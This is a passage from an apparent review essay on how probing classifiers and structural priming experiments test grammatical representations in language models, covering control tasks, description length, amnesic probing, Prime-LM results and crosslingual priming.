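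A later study shows why such differences between languages are hard to interpret. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) trained a probe in each of 17 languages to separate correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement, using XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model that predicts the next token. A probe trained on one language tended to do worse in another the more the two grammars differed, with a correlation of −0.66. This may reflect a shared representation that weakens with distance, but in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic the probe did no better than guessing even on its own language. Without those four the correlation was −0.47, though excluding them would probably have weakened it anyway, since they were among the five most distant languages. Rahbar concludes that this design cannot separate less sharing from worse measurement.

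This objection applies less to the poor transfer that Chi and colleagues found for Chinese. When they trained their probe on Chinese, it worked about as well relative to the baselines as it did on other languages, so the poor transfer more likely reflects a real difference in how the model encodes Chinese.

### Finding a property or learning it

A probe with a high score may have learned the property from its training labels instead of finding it in the model's states. Even if the states encode the property, the model may not use it. These two possibilities need separate tests.

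Hewitt and Liang tested for memorisation with a control task. They gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "the" might always count as a verb. The labels have no linguistic basis, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

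The linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task with random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its score on real parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could memorise arbitrary labels almost as well. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. The control task also complicates comparisons between layers, because a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

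Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, a sender has both the states and the labels, and a receiver has only the states. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, and any regular relation between states and labels shortens the message. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, sending that label takes one bit, or two bits if the probability is 1/4.

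The receiver has no probe at the start, so the sender transmits the labels in $S$ blocks. The $n_1$ labels in the first block cost $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

$$L=n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{b=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\in\text{block }b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j\mid h_j)}$$

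Here $L$ is the total length of the message in bits, and $q_{b-1}(y_j\mid h_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before block $b$ assigns to $y_j$, the correct label for the word with state $h_j$. If the states have a clear structure, the probe predicts well after a few examples and $L$ is small. If the probe has to memorise thousands of arbitrary pairings, the labels in the early blocks take many bits to encode.

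On ELMo's first layer, a large probe predicted real part-of-speech labels with 97.5% accuracy and random labels with 91.9%, but the description length was 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), although the real labels still had a shorter description length, at 173 kilobits against 302. Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

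Neither method rules out that a probe is detecting something in the sentence that correlates with the structure, rather than the structure itself. A probe for passives could score almost perfectly, with high selectivity and a short description length, by detecting "by" and a form of "be". Psychologists misinterpreted Bock and Loebell's locatives because of the same two words. Probing studies therefore need controlled sentences as much as priming studies do.

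### Information that a model does not use

An invented network shows why even a perfect and selective probe leaves the question of use open. The network reads the beginning of a sentence and chooses between "was" and "were". Its hidden state has two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is 1 if the most recent noun is singular and −1 if it is plural. The second, $h_2$, is 1 if the subject is singular and −1 if it is plural. The output depends only on $h_1$:

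$$P(\text{was})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2h_1}}$$

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | P(was) | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | was |
| The key to the cabinets | −1 | 1 | 0.12 | was |
| The keys to the cabinet | 1 | −1 | 0.88 | were |
| The keys to the cabinets | −1 | −1 | 0.12 | were |

A probe that reads $h_2$ identifies the subject's number in all four cases, but the network ranks the wrong verb higher in two of them. Setting $h_2$ to zero would change none of the network's predictions. Someone who saw only the probe's score might conclude that the network follows the English agreement rule, when it makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. Priming experiments measure the network's output, so researchers who use them, such as Michaelov and colleagues, can claim to close this gap between what a probe can decode and what the network uses.

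In a real model no single number encodes a property, so researchers have to find the relevant directions before they can remove them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed from the states every direction the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered states to BERT's final step, which predicts words, and measured how much its accuracy fell. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

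With all 768 dimensions of its states intact, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Its accuracy was so high because it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
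| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found practically no relation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions (rank correlation 0.085). With only six properties, that test could easily miss a moderate relation, so the results for individual properties are better evidence. Probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 59% of the time, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after the boundary information was removed. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4.

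Elazar and colleagues' result for dependency relations, the property closest to syntax, is the least informative. They removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's representations, which destroys nearly all the information whichever directions are chosen. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, targeted and random removal both left 4.7% accuracy. By their own criterion, this is no evidence that BERT uses dependency relations to predict words.

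How much BERT relied on part-of-speech information to predict a hidden word varied greatly with the kind of word. Without that information, its accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT often put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and".

Amnesic probing removes only information that a linear probe can find, and it can also remove information correlated with the target. Its results apply only to the layer tested. When the word was masked, removing phrase-boundary information from the middle layers did reduce BERT's accuracy, so the model may use that information there but not in the final layer.

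The mismatch between what probes can decode and what a model uses also occurs in more recent models and outside grammar. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes of Qwen3 14B could often recover which broader category a concept belongs to, but that the directions they found had only weak control over the model's word predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects, where replacing some internal states changed the count although probes could recover little about the count from them. A low probe score therefore does not prove that a model lacks or ignores a property.

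### What probes can do that output tests cannot

A probe can locate a distinction by layer and by word, which the probability of a whole sentence cannot do. In multilingual BERT, syntax trees were easiest to recover from the seventh or eighth of twelve layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses structural probes to trace how syntactic information builds up from layer to layer. However, the layers where a probe can recover information may not be the ones where the model uses it. When a word was masked in BERT, probes recovered its part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing that information did the most damage around the third layer and in the twelfth.

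Probes can also detect knowledge that an output test misses. The invented network would score 50% on an agreement test, the same as a network that has no information about the subject and guesses. A probe can tell the two networks apart. That difference matters to someone who wants to know what a model could learn to do with a little further training, or whether text alone teaches a grammatical distinction.

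Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, point out that a sentence's probability also depends on word frequency, length and plausibility, so a preference for the grammatical version need not come from grammar. They therefore probed the internal states of 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. Their probe, which has almost no capacity to memorise, subtracts the average state of the ungrammatical sentences from that of the grammatical ones and classifies a new sentence by whether its state points in the resulting direction. They first subtracted each token's average state so that word identity could not drive the result, and they compared every probe with one trained on shuffled labels.

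The direction separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a wide range of models. It generalised across many grammatical phenomena and, to some degree, across languages, and other properties of the sentences could not fully explain the separation. Li and Kim also probed the token just before the point where a sentence goes wrong and found essentially nothing, as expected. However, all 25 models had already scored above chance on an output test of grammar, so the study contains no model whose grammatical knowledge only a probe could detect. The study also did not test whether the models use the direction.

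### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If the trees that probes recover guide a model's behaviour, models with better probe scores should perhaps make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model, including the structural probe, and measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

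None of the three probes predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. Structural probe scores explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant. Two of the probes predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. But Agarwal and colleagues treat this result with caution, because a control probe they had trained to recover word meanings rather than syntax also predicted accuracy on one BLiMP phenomenon.

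For four difficult sets of pairs, they then checked sentence by sentence whether the structural probe had found the one edge that seems to matter, such as the link between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's success matched the model's only 40 to 60% of the time, which is roughly what two unrelated results would give if each were right about half the time.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that output tests remain the gold standard. Their results undermine the use of a probe score as a measure of grammatical ability. They are weaker evidence that the models ignore syntax, because a model needs only a few syntactic relations to judge a BLiMP pair, while the probe's score averages over every edge in the tree. Agarwal and colleagues also compared models without intervening on their states, so the results cannot show what any one model uses.

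Researchers still use probes. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) follows Hewitt and Manning's protocol, with $k=64$, to look for finer syntactic distinctions in English. The objections to probing are now standard too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for judging probe accuracy, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats the warning that a model may not rely on a feature that a probe can read. Showing that a model uses a feature requires changing something and observing the output. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looks for shared grammar by altering models' internal states directly.

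## The causal argument from priming, premise by premise

Researchers who run priming experiments usually change only the text a model reads, without intervening on its internal states, but several still draw conclusions about those states. A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Sinclair and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues see priming as a way around this problem because a priming effect is a change in the model's predictions.

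Sinclair and colleagues argue from English sentences that models encode structure abstractly. Michaelov and colleagues and Arnett and colleagues extend the argument to representations that several languages share. None of their papers numbers the steps, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. A congruent prime and its incongruent counterpart differ only in structure.
2. The target has a different probability after each of them, so the prime's structure has a causal effect on the model's output.
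3. Prime and target share no words, so the effect must pass through an abstract representation of the structure.
4. When prime and target are in different languages, the two languages must share that representation.

The conclusion is that shared grammatical representations causally affect the model's output.

Critics can dispute the factual claim about the experiment in each premise. For example, English passives that name the agent all need "by", so the priming might come from the repeated word rather than the structure, and two linked representations could produce the same effect as a shared one. Even with perfect controls, it is unclear whether the conclusion follows, because the experimenter changed only a sentence and the conclusion is about a representation.

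### What "causal" covers

On a common definition, A causes B if changing A and nothing else changes B. Priming experiments on language models meet this standard unusually well for changes to the input. A model with fixed weights gives the same probabilities every time it reads a given text, so an experimenter can run it on both primes for every item, and if the results differ, the change of prime caused the difference. A person who has read the PO prime cannot then read the DO prime with a fresh mind, so psychologists compare averages over many people and sentences.

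Almost any edit to a text shifts the probabilities of what comes next, so a causal claim about *structure* needs more than a difference on one item. The shift has to go the same way whatever words fill the structure. In GPT-2 Large, one of the two models with the most consistent priming in the study by Sinclair and colleagues, a target was more probable after the congruent prime 81.0% of the time for passives, 72.1% for DO, 65.4% for PO and 60.5% for actives. In the other 39.5% of active cases, the congruent prime did not raise the target's probability, and any decrease was just as causal as the increases. So "an active prime raises the probability of an active target" describes an average over many sentences. The statistical tests in these studies establish that average, since comparing the target's probability after each prime already shows the causal effect in a single case.

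"Output" here means only the probability a model assigns to a sentence the researchers wrote, although Pucci and colleagues also found priming in sentences that models complete themselves.

### The link that the experimenter does not set

The prime's structure changes the model's internal states, and the changed states change the target's probability. The experimenter chooses the prime and measures the target's probability, but does not change or examine the states in between. The experiment therefore shows the effect of an input, while the conclusion is about the effect of an internal state.

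Researchers do not always word the conclusion with that in mind. Michaelov and colleagues end their paper by saying that shared representations "causally impact" the models' outputs. In the discussion they first say that the results "suggest" a causal link and later that they "show" one. The strongest wording comes from Arnett and colleagues, who write that priming "demonstrates causal effects of grammatical representations on model outputs" without any access to internal states. Sinclair and colleagues more carefully conclude that models encode abstract structural information "to some degree", and they acknowledge that their experiments do not reveal how the factors that strengthen or weaken priming work.

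A good reply in defense of the stronger wording is that, with fixed weights, a prime can affect the target only through the model's internal states. *Some* internal state must therefore carry the effect, and we don't need an experiment to show this.

I think the reply is correct, but it leaves open what the state encodes. A PO prime and a DO prime produce states that differ in many ways, and the conclusion is true only if the difference that matters is grammatical. Two invented networks show the gap. Both choose between a PO and a DO target after reading a dative prime. Let $a$ be 1 after a PO prime and −1 after a DO prime. Let $b$ be 1 if the prime's last noun names a person and −1 if it names a thing. The two networks compute

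$$\text{Network A: }\log\frac{P(PO)}{P(DO)}=0.5a\qquad\text{Network B: }\log\frac{P(PO)}{P(DO)}=0.5b$$

"The cowboy shows an apple to the pirate" ends with a person, and "The cowboy shows the pirate an apple" ends with a thing. For primes like these, $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so the networks give identical outputs. Both have a log odds ratio of 1.0, so the odds of a PO target are about 2.7 times as high after a PO prime as after a DO prime. Neither network needs a repeated word, and both would show priming between any two languages that order the parts of a dative as English does. But only network A uses a representation of the dative structure, while network B only tracks how the last sentence ended.

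A better prime can distinguish the two networks. "The cowboy sends a parcel to the factory" is a PO sentence that ends with a thing, so network A would favour a PO target after it and network B a DO target. Psychologists have designed primes this way since Bock, and researchers can use the method to strengthen the argument without examining the model's internals. But each new prime rules out only an alternative that somebody has thought of. Setting $a$ to zero inside the network would test directly whether the output depends on $a$. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, did something similar in models of up to 70 billion parameters by replacing the states of part of the prime.

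Without an intervention of that sort, the phrase "causally impact their outputs" is too strong. The priming results support the slightly weaker claim that the prime's structure affects the output and that an abstract representation is the best explanation so far of how it does so.

### Priming and probing compared

Even the weaker statement says something about the model's behaviour, which a probe's score alone cannot do.

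| | Priming | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher changes | The sentence before the target | Only the probe's own weights |
| What the researcher measures | The probability of the target | How well the probe predicts a label |
| What access it requires | The probability of a chosen text | Internal states |
| What a positive result supports | The prime's structure affects the output | The states contain information that goes with the property |
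| How a positive result can mislead | Another feature of the prime may cause the effect | The model may not use the information, or the probe may have learned the property from its labels |
| How a negative result can mislead | The model may not carry the structure over to the next sentence | The states may encode the property in a form that the probe cannot read |

Priming works with any model design and does not require access to internal states, which Michaelov and colleagues count as an advantage. But the usual measures still require exact probabilities for text the researcher chooses, and companies do not always provide these for their closed models. Ding tested no closed models for this reason, and because he also needed their internal states.

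Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and this rate varied little across grammatical phenomena. Results from tests of the models' output varied more. Models handled agreement well, for instance, but did worse on phenomena where grammar interacts with meaning. Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as a further sign that a probe's success does not measure how well a model can use what it encodes, and they suspect that journals and conferences favour positive results. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared sentences. In over 85% of their test sets, probe scores had largely the same range for sentences that models judged correctly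 as for those they misjudged.

Priming tests fail more often, which makes a success more informative. Michaelov and colleagues tested seven models on twelve crosslingual sets of sentences, and on four of the sets, most of the models showed no significant effect.

Even if a probe shows that the state encodes the structure and priming shows that the structure affects the output, the two results together do not show that the network's representation of the structure affects the output. Suppose network B also stored $a$ in its state without using it. A probe would read $a$ perfectly and the priming effect would be as strong as before, but the network's representation of the dative would still not affect its output. Only an intervention on the state itself could reveal this, and Graichen and colleagues found that just 19% of the work they reviewed used interventional methods.

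### A structure without priming

The argument can also fail in the other direction, when a model has the representation but shows no priming. Suppose a model resets its state at each full stop but handles datives perfectly within a sentence. It predicts "to" after "The chef gives a hat" and a thing after "The chef gives the swimmer", even with nouns and verbs that it has hardly ever seen together. Replacing its PO state with its DO state halfway through a sentence would change the rest of the sentence. This model has an abstract representation that causally affects its output, so the conclusion drawn in premise 3 is true of it. But it retains nothing from the prime when the target begins, so every target has the same probability after a congruent prime as after an incongruent one. The priming effect is $\log 1=0$ for every item, and testing more sentences would not change that.

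Priming therefore depends on both a representation and a tendency to carry it from one sentence to the next. As Sinclair and colleagues point out, people often repeat structures in ordinary text, so a model trained on running text can improve its predictions by learning this tendency. Learning it would not have improved the predictions of the LSTMs trained on shuffled sentences, so they closely resemble the forgetful model.

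BERT is a less clear-cut case. Hewitt and Manning recovered syntax trees from its states, but Sinclair and colleagues found only biased priming in a preliminary test of BERT and two similar models that fill in hidden words. In all three, priming had a positive effect for one structure and a negative effect for its alternative. Sinclair and colleagues suspect that these models rely less on the prime because they have access to the whole target sentence when they fill in a word.

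A prime can also have two effects that cancel out. Ding used sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", in which a reader first takes "the deer" as the object of "hunted" and then has to abandon that reading at "ran". The abandoned reading raises the probability a model gives to an object in the next sentence of this kind. The surprise at "ran" has the opposite effect, raising the probability of a new clause.

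Ding measured the outcome in two ways. The first was the model's preference for treating a noun in a new sentence as an object. The abandoned reading had a clear effect on this preference, averaging 0.72 in log odds over 22 models, or about three-quarters of the effect of a prime with a real object. The second measure was surprisal at the word that rules out the object reading in a new sentence. The average effect on surprisal was 0.05, and the effect was significantly positive in five models and significantly negative in four. Someone who had looked only at surprisal could easily have concluded that the prime had no effect.

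Some null results are informative. Arnett and colleagues trained small models on one language and then added a second, testing for crosslingual priming throughout. Their English-Dutch model showed no priming before training on the second language began, and a stable effect after as few as 600 further steps. Since the same test later detected priming in the same model, an insensitive test cannot explain the earlier null result.

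### Reading a null as a sign of separate mechanisms

Branigan and Pickering's premise lets us infer a shared representation from priming. Some researchers also take a lack of priming between two forms as evidence that people or models process them by separate mechanisms. That inference requires the converse premise, that forms with a shared mechanism will prime each other, and the forgetful model is a counterexample. Researchers address this problem by comparing priming within a form to priming between forms. If form A primes itself, the test can evidently detect priming, and something carries over between sentences. If A then fails to prime form B under the same conditions, separate mechanisms become a reasonable explanation. The comparison still needs plenty of data, because a weak effect between forms can look like no effect.

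*Neglect zero*, by Klochowicz, Schlotterbeck and colleagues, applied this reasoning to how people interpret sentences. "Fewer than three of the circles are red" is true if no circle is red, but people tend to take it to mean that some are. "Each circle is red or blue" is true if every circle is red, but people tend to assume that both colours occur. One theory attributes both to the neglect-zero effect, a tendency to ignore situations that make a sentence true only because something is absent. "Some of the circles are red" also suggests more than it states, namely that not all of them are, but the theory attributes this to the listener assuming that a speaker who meant "all" would have said "all". If the theory is right, the "fewer than" and "each … or" sentences should prime each other and the "some" sentences should prime neither. *Neglect zero* reports this pattern in people.

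In *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models*, Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues (2026) adapted the experiment for models by turning the pictures into written descriptions. In a target trial, the model reads a sentence such as "Fewer than three of the circles are red" and a description of a picture with no red circles. It can choose that picture or a second, covered one, which it should choose only if the first does not fit the sentence. Choosing the first picture means accepting that the sentence can be true when no circles are red.

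Each target follows a prime trial with two visible pictures, one of them plainly wrong, so the model has to choose the other. That picture shows an empty case in critical trials and an ordinary case in control trials. If accepting one empty case makes a model more likely to accept the next, it should accept more of them after critical primes than after control primes. The prime sentences contain "at most two", which involves the same inference as the target, "each … or" or "some". A baseline uses only filler sentences such as "Exactly three triangles are blue".

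Tanaka and colleagues ran each of six models 80 times with each type of prime and dropped the runs that got fewer than 75% of the filler questions right. This removed every run of three small Gemma 3 models and 192 of the 320 runs of the 27-billion-parameter version. The table shows the share of target trials in which people and the three remaining models accepted the empty case, pooling trials after critical and control primes.

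| Prime sentence | People | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "at most two" | 64.7% | 97.1% | 74.1% | 98.8% |
| "each … or" | 44.0% | 95.6% | 72.3% | 98.5% |
| "some" | 38.7% | 96.2% | 29.8% | 99.0% |
| Baseline | 49.0% | 97.2% | 49.5% | 99.1% |

With every type of prime sentence, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout were significantly *less* likely to accept the empty case after critical primes than after control primes. GPT-5 nano showed no significant priming. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that the neglect-zero effect may not occur in these models. They call the Gemma regression inappropriate but still draw on it in their discussion.

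We can't determine from these results whether the models use separate mechanisms, because the positive control failed. "At most two" did not prime "fewer than three" in any model, even though both phrases invite the same inference.

The acceptance rates are more useful than the priming effects. GPT-5 nano accepted the empty case 99.1% of the time in the baseline, so a prime could hardly raise the rate. But this near-perfect rate is itself good evidence that GPT-5 nano does not neglect zero in this task. The evidence that Llama 4 Scout has no neglect-zero effect is much weaker. It did not show human-like priming, but it rejected the empty case in the baseline about as often as people did. It may have been guessing, since there were only two options, though it answered 90.7% of the filler questions correctly in those runs.

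Llama's rates after the different primes group as the theory predicts, with "at most two" and "each … or" close together and "some" far below. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that "some" involves a different mechanism. However, accepting an empty case in the prime made Llama less likely to accept one in the target, so something else in those trials must explain the high rates after "at most two" and "each … or". A fairer test would need a model that accepts the empty case about half the time and in which "at most two" primes "fewer than three". Only then would a lack of priming from "some" be evidence of a separate mechanism.

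## Whether priming reflects structure or repeated words

Premise 1 of the causal argument is that a congruent prime and its incongruent counterpart differ only in structure. English rarely allows this. A passive that names the agent contains "by" and a form of "be", which the active version lacks, and a PO sentence contains a preposition that the DO version lacks. An experimenter cannot remove these words from the prime but can choose a target that does not repeat them, as premise 3 requires. If the target does repeat them, a model could show priming just by giving a higher probability to words that have already occurred. Language models strongly tend to do this, and they sometimes get stuck repeating one sentence when they generate text freely.

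### Greek priming in models without Greek

Michaelov and colleagues accidentally found the clearest case of priming that probably reflects repeated words. They reused 48 Greek prime sentences from an experiment by Kotzochampou and Chondrogianni, which had found active/passive priming in 25 native speakers. Two of the seven models they tested, the multilingual PolyLM 1.7B and PolyLM 13B, showed significant Greek-to-Greek priming even though their developers had not trained them on Greek. Every passive in the set contains the preposition "από", and Michaelov and colleagues think the models most likely raised the probability of a word that had just occurred.

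A model with no Greek grammar could produce this result if it merely doubled the probability of "από" once the word had appeared. Suppose the passive and active targets both have a probability of 0.02 after an active prime. After a passive prime, the passive target rises to 0.04 and the active target stays at 0.02. The normalised probability of the passive, which is the measure Michaelov and colleagues use, then rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The PE would be 0.69 for passives and 0 for actives, showing that the effect is one-sided. But people often show a one-sided effect too, so this pattern alone does not identify a copying model.

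The explanation is plausible but indirect, because Michaelov and colleagues did not repeat the test with passives that leave out the agent and its preposition. Their crosslingual tests support the explanation. The two PolyLM models, which were not trained on Greek, showed no significant priming between Greek and English in either direction, while all five XGLM models, which were trained on Greek, showed priming from Greek to English.

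The finding also weakens the other single-language results in the same study. All seven models showed significant priming on all four single-language sets, which covered Dutch, Greek and Mandarin. On the Greek set, the XGLM models may have succeeded in the same way as the PolyLM models, and the test could not show whether they did.

### Prime-LM and its core set

Sinclair and colleagues designed their corpus, Prime-LM, to control word repetition. They wrote a template for each structure, such as "article noun verb article noun preposition article noun" for the PO, and filled the templates with 119 nouns, 48 transitive verbs and 16 verbs that take two objects, all among the 5,000 most common words in a large corpus of American English. Three native speakers checked a sample of sentences for every verb. The corpus contains about 1.3 million prime-target pairs, divided between a core set and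 variants that each relax one of the core set's restrictions.

In the core set, the prime and target share no nouns or verbs. They also contain no words that people associate with each other, which Sinclair and colleagues checked against a database of volunteers' responses to cue words. One sentence uses "a" or "an" and the other uses "the". In PO pairs, one uses "to" and the other uses "for", a precaution Bock also took with people in 1989. A typical pair is "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and "The professor sent the tea to the band", which share no words.

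Passive pairs cannot meet this standard because both sentences need "by". Sinclair and colleagues could only vary the auxiliary, alternating "is" and "was". The datives are therefore the better test of premise 3, although prime and target still share more than a dative structure. They have the same sequence of word classes, and they usually mention the thing and its recipient in the same order.

Sinclair and colleagues ran the core set on eleven transformers: five versions of GPT-2, three sizes of DialoGPT (GPT-2 fine-tuned on conversations) and three sizes of GPT-Neo, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. Only GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL had positive priming effects for all four structures. The smaller GPT-2 models showed priming for actives, passives and only one of the datives, DO. DialoGPT Small had a large positive effect for passives and a negative one for actives, meaning that an active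 target was more probable after a passive prime than after an active one.

Larger models did not show stronger priming. In the GPT-2 family, the larger models had more even dative effects. In the DialoGPT family, they lost the bias towards passives but gained one towards double-object (DO) datives. Models in the same family had the same training data, so the data alone cannot explain these differences, but Sinclair and colleagues could not identify the cause.

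In GPT-2 Large, the congruent prime raised the target's probability most often for passives, the only structure with a repeated word. Copying "by" could explain why the effect was most frequent there. It cannot easily explain the effect on actives, which have no "by" to repeat, and it does not apply to datives.

### What strengthens and weakens the effect

Sinclair and colleagues ran all their further experiments on GPT-2 Large because its priming was among the most consistent, so the results come from a favourable case. The examples below all pair an active prime with a passive target, but the same changes apply to every structure.

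| Change to the core set | Prime | Target | Priming compared with the core set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar verbs | The chief struck the mayor | A bishop was beaten by a hero | Stronger, though less so for PO |
| One repeated noun | The girl smelled the chicken | A chicken was prepared by a pilot | Stronger |
| Repeated verb | A woman used a computer | The iron was used by the father | Stronger than with repeated nouns |
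| Repeated function words | The soldier wanted the pie | The book was carried by the manager | Stronger, with the largest gain for active and DO |
| Implausible prime | The newspaper grabbed the pot | A key is removed by an attorney | Weaker for passive and DO, negative for active and PO |
| More complex prime | An active sentence about "a lady with a red bag" | The juice was purchased by the child | Weaker in some cases, always positive |

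Similar meaning helped almost as a threshold would. A similar verb alone raised priming about as much as similar nouns did, and making every content word similar added little more, except for DO. (This last set was small, with 228 active/passive pairs and 1,648 dative pairs.)

To judge the size of the gains from repeated words, Sinclair and colleagues also measured the PE when prime and target were the same sentence. This ceiling was 2.5 for actives, 7.2 for passives, 9.2 for PO and 10.1 for DO, and no overlap condition reached it. Because the ceilings differ so much, equal PEs do not mean equal priming across structures. A PE of 1 is 40% of the maximum for an active sentence but only 10% for a DO sentence.

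The experiment with implausible primes counts most heavily against a strong claim of abstraction. If a model encoded the PO structure independently of its content, "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate" should prime other PO sentences about as well as a sensible sentence would. Ivanova and colleagues found in 2012 and 2017 that people show similar priming from anomalous sentences. In GPT-2 Large, however, the effect turned negative for PO and active targets. The negative PO score may come partly from the opening words that PO and DO targets share. That explanation does not work for actives, because an active target and its passive counterpart differ from the second word on.

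### Distance and repeated exposure

If priming in a language model resembles residual activation in people, it should weaken as other sentences come between prime and target. Sinclair and colleagues tested this by placing a prime among three short filler sentences, such as "you might come", and moving the prime from first to last position. Priming was much stronger when the prime was close to the target. At the greatest distance, it fell sharply for datives but remained fairly high for actives and passives. In people, Bock and Griffin had found priming undiminished after ten intervening sentences.

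In a second experiment, one to five congruent primes preceded the target. The PE rose with every added prime for all four structures. Sinclair and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model encodes structure, because the primes have little in common except their structure.

However, they compared the series of congruent primes with a *single* incongruent prime:

$$\log P(T_X\mid P_X^{+})-\log P(T_X\mid P_Y)$$

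where $P_X^{+}$ is the series. Five stiff little sentences built from a template could make any sixth sentence of that kind more probable, whatever its structure. A series of five incongruent primes would have shown how much of the rise comes from structure, but the formula does not include one. The distance experiment has the same mismatch, since the incongruent prime there has no fillers around it. The damage is smaller in that case, because every context with a congruent prime has four sentences and the comparison between positions remains fair.

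### A sequence of word classes or a hierarchy

Even without shared words, priming might not depend on phrase structure. Every core PO sentence has the same sequence of word classes, so a model might carry over "article, noun, preposition, article, noun" without grouping the words into phrases. Linguists describe sentences as hierarchies of phrases. In a PO sentence, the verb combines with a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, and each phrase can be long or short without changing the structure above it.

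Sinclair and colleagues made noun phrases more complex to test whether the model represents a sentence as a hierarchy or as a sequence of word classes. They added an adjective, a phrase starting with "with" or "from", or both, as in "the awful tea from Spain". They changed the prime, the target, or both, and when they changed both, they used different additions in each. The additions should disrupt priming if the model represents a sequence of word classes, but not if it represents a hierarchy.

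The result fell between the two predictions. All the effects stayed positive, but several shrank. With a complex prime, for example, priming did not change for actives but clearly declined for passives. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that the model encodes some hierarchical information, and that the uniform sentences of the core set probably inflated some of the effects measured on it.

Their first conclusion is the weaker one. At most one noun phrase per sentence became more complex, so most of the word-class sequence stayed the same, and a model that matches fragments of that sequence would also show reduced but positive priming. Pucci and colleagues offer a related argument from sentences that models complete. About 70% of the completions with the primed dative structure were longer than the prime, so they cannot be exact copies of its word classes. But a model could copy the word-class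 sequence for the dative and then keep writing, so length is only weak evidence that the model uses hierarchical structure.

### Priming in larger models

Jumelet and colleagues ran the dative part of Prime-LM on eight models. The smallest was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and the other seven had about seven billion each. Six of those were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions or converse. The seventh was Zephyr, another tuned version of Mistral.

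In the core set, PO and DO priming scores were negatively correlated in every model (−0.72 to −0.77), so an item with strong PO priming usually had weak or negative DO priming. Only 26 to 38% of items showed priming in both directions. The imbalance between PO and DO priming was greater in newer and larger models, with GPT-2 Large showing the least and Llama-2-chat the most. In most models priming was stronger for DO targets, whereas people usually show stronger priming for PO.

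The figure of 26 to 38% looks like a failure, since a pair of coins would both land heads 25% of the time. But coins are the wrong comparison for two scores with a strong negative correlation. If a model had no priming at all, and its scores scattered around zero in a bell-shaped way with correlation $\rho$, the share of items with two positive scores would be

$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

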